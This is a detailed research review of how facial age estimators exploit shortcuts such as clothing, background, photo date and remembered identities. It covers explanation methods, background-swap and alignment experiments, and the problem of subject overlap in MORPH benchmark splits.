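The two versions of VGG-16 produced different heatmaps on the Adience photographs, although both were trained on the same Adience images. The version pretrained only on ImageNet gave more relevance to the background and clothing, while the version pretrained on celebrity faces concentrated on facial features. The ImageNet version was also less accurate, placing 56.5% of faces in the correct age group, compared with 62.8% for the other version, and 90.0% within one group of the correct one, compared with 95.8%.

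The ImageNet version's deficit of about six points is probably not due to the background alone, because the other version had already trained on a huge number of faces labelled with age. The gender results support this reading. VGG-16 recognised gender with 92.6% accuracy after ImageNet alone and 92.2% after the celebrity faces. If the gain for age had come mostly from concentrating on the face, gender accuracy should have risen too.

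Lapuschkin and colleagues also printed only a handful of heatmaps for age, and they did not measure how much relevance fell outside the face across the whole test set. They did not change the background of any photograph to see whether the prediction changed. Their result gives good reason to suspect that an age network can rely on clothing and background, particularly after general training, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or how many years it adds to an estimated age.

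### Infants with stretched faces

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran one test that changed the images, using two versions of Adience that differ in face alignment. In one, the software only rotates each face until it is level. In the other, it also warps the face so that its features lie near standard positions. Both versions contain the same people and photographs, so a network that depends on the geometry of its training images should do worse on the version it was not trained on.

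| GoogleNet trained on | Starting weights | Tested on the same alignment | Tested on the other alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warped faces | Random | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| Rotated faces | Random | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| Warped faces | ImageNet | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| Rotated faces | ImageNet | 57.4% | 53.6% |

Accuracy dropped by as much as 9.7 points, though nothing about the people had changed. CaffeNet fell further, from 52.1% to 40.3%, below the 45.1% that Eidinger and colleagues had reached in 2014 without a neural network. These drops are much firmer evidence than the heatmaps because they come from altering the input and counting the errors.

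The warping particularly hurt age estimates for small children. It fits faces to positions that suit adults, so it tended to stretch infants' faces vertically. Lapuschkin and colleagues show five children from the 0–2 group who were classified correctly with rotation alone but placed at least one group too old after warping. GoogleNet put one of them in the 8–13 group. A face lengthens as a child grows, so a network that has correctly learned this will overestimate the age of a stretched infant. This error comes from the image preparation rather than a shortcut, but the same step could also create a shortcut. A network trained on warped faces might learn that an oddly stretched face belongs to a baby, and that cue would disappear if the alignment software changed.

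GoogleNet with random starting weights reached 56.2% on rotated faces when trained on both versions together, better than with either version alone. The networks trained this way lost less than a point on warped faces. Mixing the versions also doubled the number of training images, so the gain is not all due to variety.

### What heatmaps miss

Lapuschkin and colleagues could recognise clothing in a heatmap because clothing is easy to see and to name. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where nobody knows what to look for. In one of their tasks, which resembles age estimation, a network sorts X-rays of hands into five groups by bone age. They planted a cue in the X-rays of children before puberty: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a network as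 reliant on the cue if adding it to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group, and as normal if each planted cue moved fewer than 10%.

Researchers tested four heatmap methods, though not LRP. On X-rays with a tag, heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag highlighted it, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a perfect heatmap (1 means identical). But heatmaps of normal networks that ignored the tag also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the network used it. The methods could not conclusively identify a reliant network when the X-rays had no tag. They also did badly when the shortcut was a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

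Researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). When the network relied on a planted cue, people who saw only its predictions gave a median of 4, and people who saw heatmaps gave 3. The median with heatmaps was still 3 when people were told about possible cues. Only one method led people to reject the network, with a median of 2. It measures the effect of a concept that the user names beforehand.

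Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than this suggests. They first showed that similarity scores are a poor measure of that information, since in a simple example heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against a perfect heatmap. They then trained 200 networks on simple synthetic images, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without, and trained a classifier to tell from a heatmap which kind of network it came from. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, where guessing would give 50%. However, much of this information is invisible to people, and the classifier needs many example networks whose reliance on the cue is already known, which someone checking a single finished age estimator does not have.

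Heatmaps can still help in choosing what to test. Adebayo and colleagues recommend them for confirming a visible cue that the user already suspects, using only images that contain the cue and computing the heatmap for the class associated with it. To check a school uniform, a user would compute the heatmap for the 8–13 group on photographs of people in uniform. If the heatmap did not highlight the uniform, the estimator could still be relying on the lighting.

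Averaging over many images avoids relying on hand-picked examples. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, add up importance over 19 facial regions and accessories, and illustrate the method with a gender classifier that relies on lipstick. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, cover small patches of a face one at a time, record how much the network's confidence drops, and plot the drops on a standard face. The average hardly changed after 1,000 photographs, and for an age network it covered the whole face. But this method plots only points on the face, so it would not reveal that a network relied heavily on the background.

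John and colleagues also ran an experiment to test what a heatmap suggested. Their map for a gender network was strongest at the corners of the eyes, and they suspected the network was using eye makeup because its training photographs showed celebrities. They collected a small sample of internet photographs of people with and without eye makeup. In every case, the network was less confident that a man was male when he wore it, and sometimes its answer changed. For age, *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes the heatmaps of a FairFace model as mostly inconclusive, but editing the clothing colour and lighting in some photographs noticeably changed the estimate.

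### Swapping the background

Object recognition has a better test for the effect of backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one set of images, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, so a dog on one lawn might be pasted onto another lawn. In a second set, it came from a photograph of a randomly chosen class.

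The same-class set controls for the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, which can lower accuracy even if the background doesn't matter. The same-class and random sets both have these edges, so the difference between them measures the effect of the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 96.3% on untouched photographs, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, so the background accounts for 14.3 points. Comparing the random set with the untouched photographs would have given 20.7 points, about 6 of which come from the pasting.

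When trained on all of ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost only 6.0 points in this comparison. Finer classes and more data explained little of that improvement, and Xiao and colleagues left the cause open. Their most effective fix was training on objects with random backgrounds, which raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs.

They also hid the object and trained networks on the background alone. These networks recognised 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. An object is hard to hide completely, because the size of the blank area shows how big it was. A network trained only on cut-out objects on black still scored about 23% on pictures without any object. Blacking out a face would cause the same problem, since the size of the black box shows the size of the head. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) also uses the cut-out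 method, placing objects on plain black, plain white and random noise to separate them from their surroundings.

The test would need little change for age estimation. Researchers would cut out each head, paste it onto a background from a photograph of someone in the same age group and then onto one from a random age group, and compare the errors. Because age is a number, they could also measure the direction of the effect. If the model estimated ten-year-olds as five years older on backgrounds from photographs of sixty-year-olds than on backgrounds from photographs of other ten-year-olds, the estimate would have moved by a tenth of the fifty-year difference between the backgrounds. Clothing would need a separate swap, because collars and shoulders stay with the head or go with the background depending on where the cut falls.

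A search of preprints found no test that swaps the backgrounds of photographs given to a face-age estimator. The closest background-only test used worms. *Celeganser*, a 2020 study of nematodes, trained networks to estimate a worm's age in hours from different parts of the image, and a network trained on the background alone did better than one trained on the worm's silhouette. The researchers had expected the background to be informative. The nearest experiments on people hide the face, and were run by researchers who wanted a model to use the rest of the person.

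### A model that takes in the body

*MiVOLO* (Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, 2023) estimates age and gender from two inputs, a crop of the face and a crop of the whole person. The network cuts both crops into small patches and turns the patches into features. It then uses the features of each crop to update those of the other, a step called cross-attention, and merges the two sets to predict an age and a gender. During training, Kuprashevich and Tolstykh blanked the face input half the time, if the body crop was usable, and the body input a tenth of the time, so the model had to learn to work with either one alone.

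They tested it on IMDB-Clean, a cleaned version of the IMDb photographs, and on their own benchmark, LAGENDA, which has everyday photographs of 84,192 people, with roughly equal numbers in each five-year age group. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in years. For the body-only column, they removed every face.

| Trained on | Tested on | Face only | Body only | Face and body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
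| IMDB-Clean | IMDB-Clean | 4.35 | 6.87 | 4.24 |
| IMDB-Clean | LAGENDA | 5.40 | 10.52 | 5.33 |
| LAGENDA team's own photographs | IMDB-Clean | 4.15 | 6.66 | 4.09 |
| LAGENDA team's own photographs | LAGENDA | 4.09 | 7.41 | 3.99 |

The body contains a lot of information about age. The best body-only result on LAGENDA has an average error of 7.4 years, whereas always answering 40 would give an average error of 20 years if ages were spread evenly from 0 to 80. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh point out that the body-only error on IMDB-Clean, 6.66 years, is lower than the 7.2-year average error of their human annotators on photographs from that dataset. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the body-only tests left out photographs without a usable body crop, 16% of IMDB-Clean and 11% of LAGENDA.

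When the face is visible, though, adding the body improves the estimate by only 0.06 to 0.11 years, or about a month. The body-only result also doesn't separate clothing from background, because the crop is a rectangle around the person. The software erases other people and objects that overlap the crop, but some of the surroundings remain. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh write that using exact body outlines would be an improvement.

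*P-Age* (2023) reports the same kind of result for moving bodies. Its model, which sorts people in videos by age group, was right 77.6% of the time with faces blurred and 76.9% with faces blacked out.

### A model that weights the parts of the face

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *FP-Age*, took the opposite approach and tried to direct the network to the informative parts of the face. They started from a face-parsing network, which assigns each pixel to one of 11 classes, such as left eye, upper lip, skin or background. Their module splits the network's features into 11 groups and keeps each group only where the corresponding region lies. It then multiplies each group by a weight between 0 and 1, which it calculates afresh for every photograph:

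V_k = a_k · (M_k · U_k),

where U_k is a group of features, M_k the mask for region k and a_k the weight. With this module the estimator had an MAE of 4.68 years on IMDB-Clean, against 4.96 without it. Most of the gain came from the parsing features themselves, since the same system built on general ImageNet features had an MAE of 7.10.

Lin and colleagues also created IMDB-Clean. For each celebrity, they used a face-recognition network to group all the detected faces by identity, kept the largest group, and then checked the doubtful cases by hand. This method avoids a problem of the earlier clean-ups, which used an age model to decide which labels to trust.

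The eyes and mouth received high weights and the nose the lowest. Surprisingly, the background received a higher weight than the skin. Lin and colleagues suggest that the parsing network classifies beards, glasses and accessories as background, and that these give hints about age. That is plausible, but it would put a beard and a bookshelf in the same class, so the weight doesn't show which of them the network uses. The module also doesn't exclude the background, because the network combines the weighted features with a second, unmasked set before estimating age, and the image preparation enlarges the face but keeps the rest of the photograph. Blanking out everything except the face would exclude the background more reliably, but it would also remove the hair and beard.

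### When clothing is evidence

Neither design shows whether an age estimator should use clothing. *TAA-GCN* (2023) defends using it with a photograph of a teacher and a student whose faces are only partly visible. Their posture, skeleton and clothes distinguish them when their faces cannot. The paper still calls these cues "soft biometrics", meaning that they help estimate a person's age but do not define it.

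Log-odds weights can show when clothing helps an age estimate and when it harms it. Suppose a model weights each cue by the log-odds that it correctly indicates whether someone is an adult. A clear face that is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73, and clothing that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the model follows the face when they conflict. If the face is blurred and right only 60% of the time, its weight falls to 0.41 and the model rightly follows the clothing. Now suppose clothing was right 90% of the time in the training photographs because of how they were collected. Its weight rises to 2.20, and the model follows it over even a clear face. Clothing is then a shortcut wherever it is less closely linked to age than it was in the training photographs.

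It therefore matters whether the link between clothing and age holds in other collections, and MiVOLO's results partly test this. On LAGENDA, the version trained on celebrities did worse than the version trained on everyday photographs, by 3.1 years with the body alone and 1.3 years with the face alone. The difference between body and face is smaller as a proportion of the error, at 42% against 32%. The everyday version also had more training images. Evidence from the body seems to transfer somewhat less well than evidence from the face.

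As with makeup, whether a model should use clothing as a cue depends on whether it is meant to predict apparent or real age. LAGENDA's labels come from ten viewers' guesses of each person's age, so predicting a higher age for someone in a cardigan can be correct on that dataset, whereas IMDB-Clean's labels are real ages.

If an age estimator relies on clothing, a child might get past an age gate by wearing a parent's jacket. MiVOLO would be easy to test for this because it takes the face and body as separate inputs. Researchers could pair a child's face with an adult's body, without editing either image, and measure how much the estimate changes. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh report no such test. Sarridis and colleagues tested MiVOLO with drawn-on beards but gave it only the face, because their datasets consist of face crops.

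## Photo date and image quality as clues to age

Cropping a photograph tightly around the face removes most of the clothing and background, but it leaves other clues to the photo's date. Old film photographs have visible grain and often a colour cast, early digital cameras recorded few pixels, and hairstyles go out of fashion. Whether these clues help a model predict age depends on how the dataset's age labels were obtained.

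Many web collections calculate age labels by subtracting a person's date of birth from the date of the photo, as IMDB-WIKI does with celebrities. Rothe and colleagues had each picture's year and assumed it was taken on 1 July, so a label is wrong by half a year at most. This error matters less than the subtraction itself, which makes every label depend on the photo's date.

### How much the date gives away

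Let Y be the year of the photograph and B the subject's year of birth, so that age is A = Y − B. Suppose that Y and B are independent, which happens when a collection shows the same generation of people decade after decade. The variance of the difference is then the sum of the two variances:

Var(A) = Var(Y) + Var(B).

Age is the photo year minus the birth year. If the two are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 years, the variance of age is 100 + 144 = 244, and its standard deviation is 15.6 years. Knowing the photo year reduces that standard deviation to 12 years, even without looking at the face. The best guess is then the photo year minus the average birth year. If that average is 1960, the best guess is 25 for everyone photographed in 1985 and 45 for everyone photographed in 2005.

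A network also sees the face. Suppose that age estimated from the face alone has an error with a standard deviation of 6 years. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, 1/36 for the face and 1/144 for the date, so the face gets 80% of the weight and the date 20%. The error of this estimate has a standard deviation of 5.4 years, against 5.6 for a model that ignores the date, so the date hardly improves the score. But if the same face appeared in a picture that looked 30 years older, the estimate would drop by six years, which is 20% of 30. If the face were blurred and the estimate from it had an error of 12 years, the two weights would be equal and the drop would be 15 years.

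This result depends heavily on Y and B being independent. In a collection of school yearbooks, every portrait shows a student of about the same age, so birth years advance in step with photo years and the date gives no information about age. Film actors are probably an intermediate case, since some work for decades while younger ones join them. If the average birth year advances by half a year for each year of photo date, knowing the date cuts the standard deviation of age only from 12.0 to 10.9 years. In MORPH, the date explains almost none of the variation in age because the mugshots cover just five years.

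Balancing the ages in a training set doesn't remove the link between age and photo date. Rothe and colleagues equalised the age distribution before training so that the network would do equally well at all ages. In the example with independent years, however, photographs of the 60-year-olds are on average eight years more recent than those of the 40-year-olds, even after a researcher draws equal numbers of both. Removing the link would require the same distribution of photo dates at every age.

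### What in a picture reveals its date

Researchers have long built software to date photographs, usually for archives rather than to estimate anyone's age. *IMAGO* (2020), which presents a collection of family albums, describes a method for dating colour photographs from 1930 to 1970 using traces of the camera and film, such as how colour changes from one pixel to the next. Other methods use what the picture shows. Jöchl and Uhl (2025), in *Temporal Image Forensics*, describe a network trained on about a million Flickr pictures from 1930 to 1999 that was off by less than 8 years on average. If the dates were spread evenly over those seven decades, always guessing the middle year would be off by 17.5 years on average. A recognisable car model also sets an earliest possible date, and clothing, hairstyles and glasses narrow the range further.

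Cropping a photo to the face removes clues to its date such as cars, but leaves hair, glasses, grain and colour. *IMAGO* describes a network that used students' faces to predict the year of 37,921 frontal yearbook portraits taken between 1928 and 2010. The network could hardly have relied on signs of ageing, because the students were all about the same age.

### Dating film stills

Paplhám and Franc (2025), in *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation*, reversed the calculation of age from birth year and photo date. If software can recognise a person and estimate their age, adding that age to their known birth year gives an estimate of the year of the photograph. They tested this on CSFD-1.6M, a new collection of 1.6 million faces in film and television stills from a Czech and Slovak film database, using each production's release year as the photo date.

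For comparison, Paplhám and Franc trained a scene-only model, which receives the whole picture but no names or birth years. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and relates them to one another. They shrank each still until its shorter side measured 384 pixels, then cropped it to a square. The network assigns a probability to each year and predicts the median. They trained it on 60% of the stills, used 20% to decide when to stop and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times with different splits. They kept all stills from a production in the same part, so the network could not score well by memorising a film's sets. They could not also keep each person in a single part, because actors who have worked together link nearly the whole collection into one group.

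The scene-only model missed the release year by an average of 3.25 years in stills where the matching software had linked at least one face to a known person, and by 5.35 years in stills with only unmatched faces. Paplhám and Franc suspect that the model learned to recognise frequent actors and associate their appearance with a period, in addition to general signs such as fashion and colour processing.

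That is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but the matched and unmatched stills differ in other ways. Matching tends to fail on masked faces, profiles and distant figures. The scene-only model was also worst on years with few training pictures, so if more of the unmatched faces came from those years, that alone would raise their error. A cleaner comparison would use only matched stills and compare actors who appear in the training films with actors who do not. Blurring the faces and measuring how much the error rises would test the idea more directly.

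Even with the larger average error of 5.35 years, a date estimate would cut the standard deviation of age in the earlier example from 15.6 to about 13.2 years, if the errors are normally distributed. An age estimator given only a face crop would have less information about the photo's date.

The date is a much stronger clue to age when a model also recognises the person, because it can then learn the birth year as well. An error of three years in the date then becomes an error of three years in the age. The published supplement to *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2026) breaks down the errors for stills with one known face by the subject's age.

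| Age of the known person | Stills | Error of the face-based date, in years | Error of the scene-only date, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1,023 | 3.05 | 4.10 |
| 10–19 | 18,462 | 3.52 | 3.76 |
| 20–29 | 104,587 | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| 30–39 | 178,522 | 3.38 | 3.30 |
| 40–49 | 146,890 | 4.60 | 3.04 |
| 50–59 | 82,255 | 5.40 | 3.09 |
| 60–69 | 38,435 | 5.61 | 3.14 |
| 70–99 | 19,475 | 6.65 | 3.41 |

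The face-based error doubles from actors in their twenties to the oldest group, while the scene-only error hardly changes, although the face-based method also had a rough record of the decades in which each actor worked. For a familiar actor in their sixties, the look of the still combined with a birth year would give a more accurate age than the face does. The two columns are not fully independent, since the scene-only model may judge the date partly by how old a familiar actor looks. Still, the date and the person's identity would help a network trained on such stills more at the ages where faces are hardest to read.

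### When the recorded year is wrong

An error in the recorded photo year shifts the age label by the same amount, so a year that is four years too late makes the label four years too high. Alvi and colleagues found IMDb timestamps that came before the actor's birth. These are easy to remove because they produce negative ages, but a year that is off by five usually produces a plausible age.

Random label errors make every model look somewhat worse than it is. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 years and the labels' errors have one of 2, the measured standard deviation will be 5.4. One-sided errors are harder to notice. If a film was shot in 2003 and released in 2005, labels based on the release year make everyone in its stills two years too old. A network trained on such labels learns to add the delay, and a test set from the same source counts the inflated ages as correct.

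Paplhám and Franc found that their face-based method dated stills a few years before their release on average, which they attribute to the delay between filming and release. But an age estimator that guesses people too young would also date the stills too early. Separating the two explanations would require stills with known shooting dates.

A collection with approximate photo dates can still be useful for training. Paplhám and Franc pre-trained one age network on about 300,000 faces from their new collection and another on a similar number from the best cleaned version of IMDB-WIKI. After further training on AgeDB, the first had an MAE of 5.46 years on that dataset and the second 6.34. Both collections have approximate dates, so the difference probably comes more from the new collection's more accurate names. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 of its faces, the software had matched 997 correctly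 and none to the wrong person.

### Networks that learn the occasion

A network can also fit photo dates in ways unrelated to changes in cameras or fashion. Jöchl and Uhl study how to put pictures from a single camera in chronological order, which forensic analysts need to do when a file's timestamp is missing or forged. Camera sensors slowly accumulate defective pixels, which a network is supposed to find. An earlier network of this kind sorted pictures into five periods with up to 88% accuracy.

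*Content Bias in Deep Learning Image Age Approximation* (2023) averaged all the pictures from each period to test what networks use to estimate a photo's age. The scenes differ, so they blur together, while a defective pixel stays in the same place and remains visible. A network that relies on these defects should therefore classify the averaged pictures as accurately as the ordinary ones.

A network might fail on averaged pictures just because they look strange, so Jöchl and Uhl first ran a control with 400 scenes rendered by a video game. They added a camera's real defects from one date to one copy of the scenes and its defects from a later date to another, so the copies differed only in their defects. For the camera with the clearer defects, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, scored 98% on the rendered pictures and about 100% on the averaged ones.

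With real photographs from ten cameras, AlexNet scored 94% on ordinary pictures and about 25% on the averages, where guessing would give 20%. Another network, trained to distinguish between two periods about four months apart, scored 86% on one camera's pictures and 80% on plain squares of their average colour. These squares contain no defects, but their colour can reflect more greenery in one of the periods.

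Jöchl and Uhl later tried to remove the scene as a clue by photographing the same objects and backgrounds in two sessions four months apart. Their networks still told the sessions apart, and for some cameras and parts of the picture they did so even on backgrounds not seen in training. Heatmaps pointed to a small piece of wood that held the background in place. The camera had tilted slightly between the sessions, and the wood was clearly visible only in the second.

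These experiments concern the age of pictures, but a film still's appearance can also reveal a person's age. Stills from one production share lighting, film stock, makeup and year, so a given actor is the same age in all of them. Paplhám, Franc and Moroz (2026), in *Few-Shot Personalized Age Estimation*, present a benchmark where the model also receives reference photographs of the same person with their ages. The difference in a person's age between two pictures equals the difference in the pictures' dates, so a model that detected matching film grain could copy the reference age. In 98% of cases the benchmark takes the references from a different film, which prevents copying within a film, but a model could still compare the general look of the two films.

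### Scanned childhood photographs

FG-NET has the same problem with ordinary people, since its recent pictures are digital and most of the rest are scanned prints. The usual test trains a model on 81 people and tests it on the one left out, which Panis and Lanitis recommend because the collection is so small. This prevents the model from recognising the person it is tested on, but the model can still use the look of a scanned print as a clue to age, because old prints look much the same from one family to another.

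The scans' usefulness as a clue to age depends on the subjects' birth years. The FG-NET dataset was released in 2004, so someone born in 1960 would be about 40 in their digital pictures, while someone born in 1990 would be at most 14.

The best result that Panis and Lanitis list for this test is an MAE of 3.17 years, compared with 4.7 for ten volunteers recruited online. These scores don't show whether the software read faces better or also used clues in the prints. FG-NET's makers recorded the image quality of every picture along with the subject's age, so anyone with the files can do a simple first check, without a neural network, by measuring how closely the two are correlated.

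### Testing whether an age estimator uses the date

These results show that pictures, including pictures of faces, carry information about their date, and that networks will use it when the task is to date a picture. They do not establish that age estimators use it, which would require evidence that the predicted age changes when only the apparent date changes.

Jamo (2025), in *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace*, came close to such a test. He resized 1,000 faces from IMDB-Clean to seven resolutions and ran two widely available estimators on every version.

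| Resolution, in pixels | DeepFace: MAE in years | InsightFace: MAE in years |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12.36 | 8.72 |
| 224 × 224 | 10.83 | 7.46 |
| 1080 × 1080 | 11.22 | 9.76 |

The errors clearly depend on image quality, but MAE does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The rise at 64 pixels could equally well mean that the estimator could no longer detect wrinkles or that it mistook a small picture for an old one. Missing detail cannot explain the rise at 1080 pixels. Both programs shrink the face to a fixed size before estimating its age, so the most likely cause is how they find or shrink it. *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (Anda, Becker and colleagues, 2020) also examined blur, noise, exposure and resolution, using Amazon's and Microsoft's services and more than 21,800 minors, to help investigators of crimes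 against children.

Blurring photos is a poor way to test whether a model uses image quality as a clue to their date, because blur also removes evidence of age. A standard measure of sharpness compares each pixel with its neighbours and calculates how much the differences vary. *Faces or Models?* (2026), a study of how software reads expressions on older faces, found that this measure followed skin texture instead of focus, since wrinkles are fine detail. The study left the measure out when adjusting for image quality, because including it would have removed part of the age effect being studied.

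A better test would start with sharp, recent portraits of people of known age. Researchers would edit copies of each portrait to add the colour cast of a 1970s print, film grain, or the paper texture of a scan, and record whether the age estimate rose or fell. The colour cast is the most useful of these edits because it makes the photograph look old but leaves the wrinkles in place. Researchers should also run a copy through the same software while keeping its modern look, to measure any effect of the processing itself.

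The two explanations predict different results. If the estimator uses the photo's apparent date, making a photo look older should lower the estimates for people of all ages. If the estimator is only losing skin detail, the estimates should fall mainly for older adults and change little for children. The size of the drop would also show how much weight the estimator gives to the date. A drop of six years for a photo that looks 30 years older means a weight of 20%, as in the example above.

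Comparing errors across real photographs from different decades would be easier but less conclusive. An estimator that uses the date should guess 40-year-olds too young in old pictures and too old in recent ones. But if 40-year-olds looked older in earlier decades, for example because more of them smoked, that would shift the errors the other way and could hide the shortcut.

Researchers could test whether the training data are responsible by training two copies of the same network, one on a collection as it stands and one on a sample with the same spread of photo dates at every age. If only the first copy lowers its age estimates for portraits that look like old photographs, it learned the cue from the link between photo date and age.

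## Repeated faces in the MORPH mugshots and failure on other datasets

The MORPH mugshots span only five years, so their dates are almost useless as a clue to age, but recognising the person is very useful. MORPH has about four photographs of each person, so a network that remembers a face from training can estimate that person's age to within a few years. Researchers use MORPH more often than any other dataset to compare age estimators, and for years most of them tested their networks on people whose faces were in the training set.

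### What a remembered face is worth

Yip, Bingham and colleagues (2018) report in *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* that police had arrested all but 457 of the 13,617 people in MORPH more than once, and one of them 53 times. The usual test is to split the images randomly, with 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set, regardless of who is in them. If a person has four photographs and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. For a person with two photographs, it is 80%.

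A program could do well on such a test without learning anything about ageing. If arrests fell evenly over the five years, two photographs of the same person would be 1.7 years apart on average. A program that recognised every test face and repeated the age from one training photograph would then have a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 1.7 years. Careful tests on people who were not in the training data mostly give MAEs of 2.5 to 2.8 years.

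A subject-exclusive split prevents this by dividing up people instead of images, so that all photographs of one person fall on the same side. Hiba and Keller (2021), in *Hierarchical Attention-based Age Estimation and Bias Estimation*, tested their method both ways and collected the published results of others. Three methods have a result for each kind of split with the same type of network:

| Method | MAE, random split | MAE, subject-exclusive split |
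|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 2.64 | 3.27 |
| Mean-variance loss | 2.16 | 2.79 |
| Hiba and Keller's method | 1.13 | 2.53 |

Hiba and Keller's method has the largest gap, probably because they first trained its network to tell apart the people in the training set. They argue that a face recognition program not trained to estimate age could get a perfect score on a random split. This is strictly true only for people who appear at the same age in both the training and test sets, but MORPH has many of them.

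A network that remembers people also reproduces errors in their labels. If police recorded the same wrong birth date for someone at every arrest, this network will score better on that person's photos than one that correctly estimates age from the face.

The problem extends beyond random splits. Guo and Mu designed an older MORPH protocol, which many later studies followed, to balance gender and race between two sets of images. Yip and colleagues point out that the sets share people, though not photographs. *Improved graph-based SFA* (2016) reported that 44% of test images show someone from the training set.

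A network trained only on age may not learn to recognise anyone. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested whether 14 networks could tell if two photographs show the same person. On the easiest benchmark, with each network set to accept 1% of the pairs that show different people, a face recognition network wrongly rejected 0.23% of the same-person pairs, while the age estimators rejected 27% to 95%. Marshalkin concludes that age estimators cannot identify individuals. Marshalkin's employer, Sumsub, makes the age estimator that rejected 27%.

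That conclusion applies to people the network didn't see in training, but a network can exploit a random split just by remembering faces it trained on. The features can also hold more identity information than this test detects. When Marshalkin trained a small network on the Sumsub estimator's fixed features, using photographs labelled by person, the rejection rate fell from 27% to 2%. The rate was still 67% for pairs of photographs taken up to 30 years apart, but MORPH's pairs are much closer in time.

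Marshalkin also concedes that an age estimator built on a frozen face recognition network would keep identity information by construction, but says nobody has deployed one. SwinAge, which *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* presents as a tool for checking enrolments in India's Aadhaar identity system, has this design. Subject-exclusive testing matters most for such networks. Vision-language models can similarly use identity when they recognise a celebrity.

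### What happened to ten years of progress

Researchers knew about the problem by 2019, when *Soft-ranking Label Encoding for Robust Facial Age Estimation* described both kinds of split and called the subject-exclusive one harder. Paplhám and Franc surveyed age estimation papers published since 2013 at CVPR and ICCV, two leading computer vision conferences. Nine used random splits of MORPH, five used special splits such as ethnically balanced ones, and two kept people separate. Of eight influential papers published elsewhere, seven used random splits and one used a special split. Paplhám and Franc put the overall share that kept people separate at about 10%, but their conference totals do not quite add up, so it is either 2 of 21 or 2 of 24.

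They then retested the methods under equal conditions. Every method used the same ResNet-50 network, image preparation and training schedule, and only the loss function and the last layer differed. For MORPH they made five subject-exclusive splits, each with 60% of the images for training, 20% for choosing the best version of the network and 20% for the final test.

With pre-training on IMDB-WIKI, the eight methods had errors on MORPH between 2.78 and 2.83 years, a spread of about 18 days. The originally published errors were 3.27 years for OR-CNN (2016), on a random split, and 2.16 years for the mean-variance loss (2018). In the new test, both had an error of 2.83 years. The original studies also differed in their networks and pre-training, so the split does not explain all of the original gap.

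Paplhám and Franc did not tune each method's settings, and a method might do better with settings chosen for this network. They argue that a real improvement should show up over a wide range of reasonable settings. That is a fair standard for a method meant to be used as is, though it leaves open how much tuning could improve any one of them. They also found that three of the specialised losses, including the two just mentioned, helped when the network started from random weights.

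Some papers still use random splits despite the criticism. *LRA-GNN* (2025) reports an MAE of 1.79 years on MORPH after a random 80/20 split, although its test on the small FG-NET dataset leaves out one whole person at a time. Its comparison table also lists 2.53 years for Hiba and Keller in a column for a random split of 5,493 photographs of white people. That figure matches their subject-exclusive result, so it most likely comes from a different test than LRA-GNN's 1.94 in the same column, and the large gap between the two is not good evidence of an improvement.

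### Newer tests that keep people apart

Sandhaus and Keller (2025), in *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images*, report only subject-exclusive results, where no person appears in both the training and test sets. Their method makes a first guess at the age, finds similar-looking people of about that age in the training set, and uses a second network to estimate the age difference between each of them and the person in the photograph. On a random split, the closest match would often be another photograph of the same person, with a known age. On the subject-exclusive split, the method's error on MORPH was 2.47 years, about three weeks lower than the 2.53 years of the best earlier method in their comparison.

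The Aadhaar study is far larger, with 1.75 million photographs of 716,846 people, and nobody in the test set appears in training. SwinAge had an MAE of 2.94 years on this test. In the same study, its MAE on MORPH was 1.57 years, much lower than other subject-exclusive results, after training on 1.45 million Indian faces and then on MORPH. The extra training may explain some of the difference, but the study also lists 19,033 people in MORPH, while Yip and colleagues found 13,617. If some people are listed under two ID numbers, their faces could be in both the training and test sets.

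Paplhám and colleagues separated people between datasets as well as within them. They trained on film stills of 41,060 people and tested on stills of 4,929 others. They also planned to test on AgeDB, which shows famous people too, so they removed everyone in AgeDB from the film collection. This removed 431 people and 64,146 images, so about three quarters of AgeDB's 568 people had been in the film collection. A subject-exclusive split within AgeDB would not have caught that overlap. The same problem could affect any network first trained on IMDB-WIKI's celebrities and then tested on AgeDB or CACD2000.

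They average the error for each person before averaging over people, so that an actor with many photographs does not dominate the score. Their basic network, which takes a single photograph without reference pictures, had an error of 3.81 years on the film stills. Without further training, its error was 4.19 years on MORPH, 5.23 on AgeDB and 4.82 on KANFace, the collection that Georgopoulos and colleagues built from dated videos.

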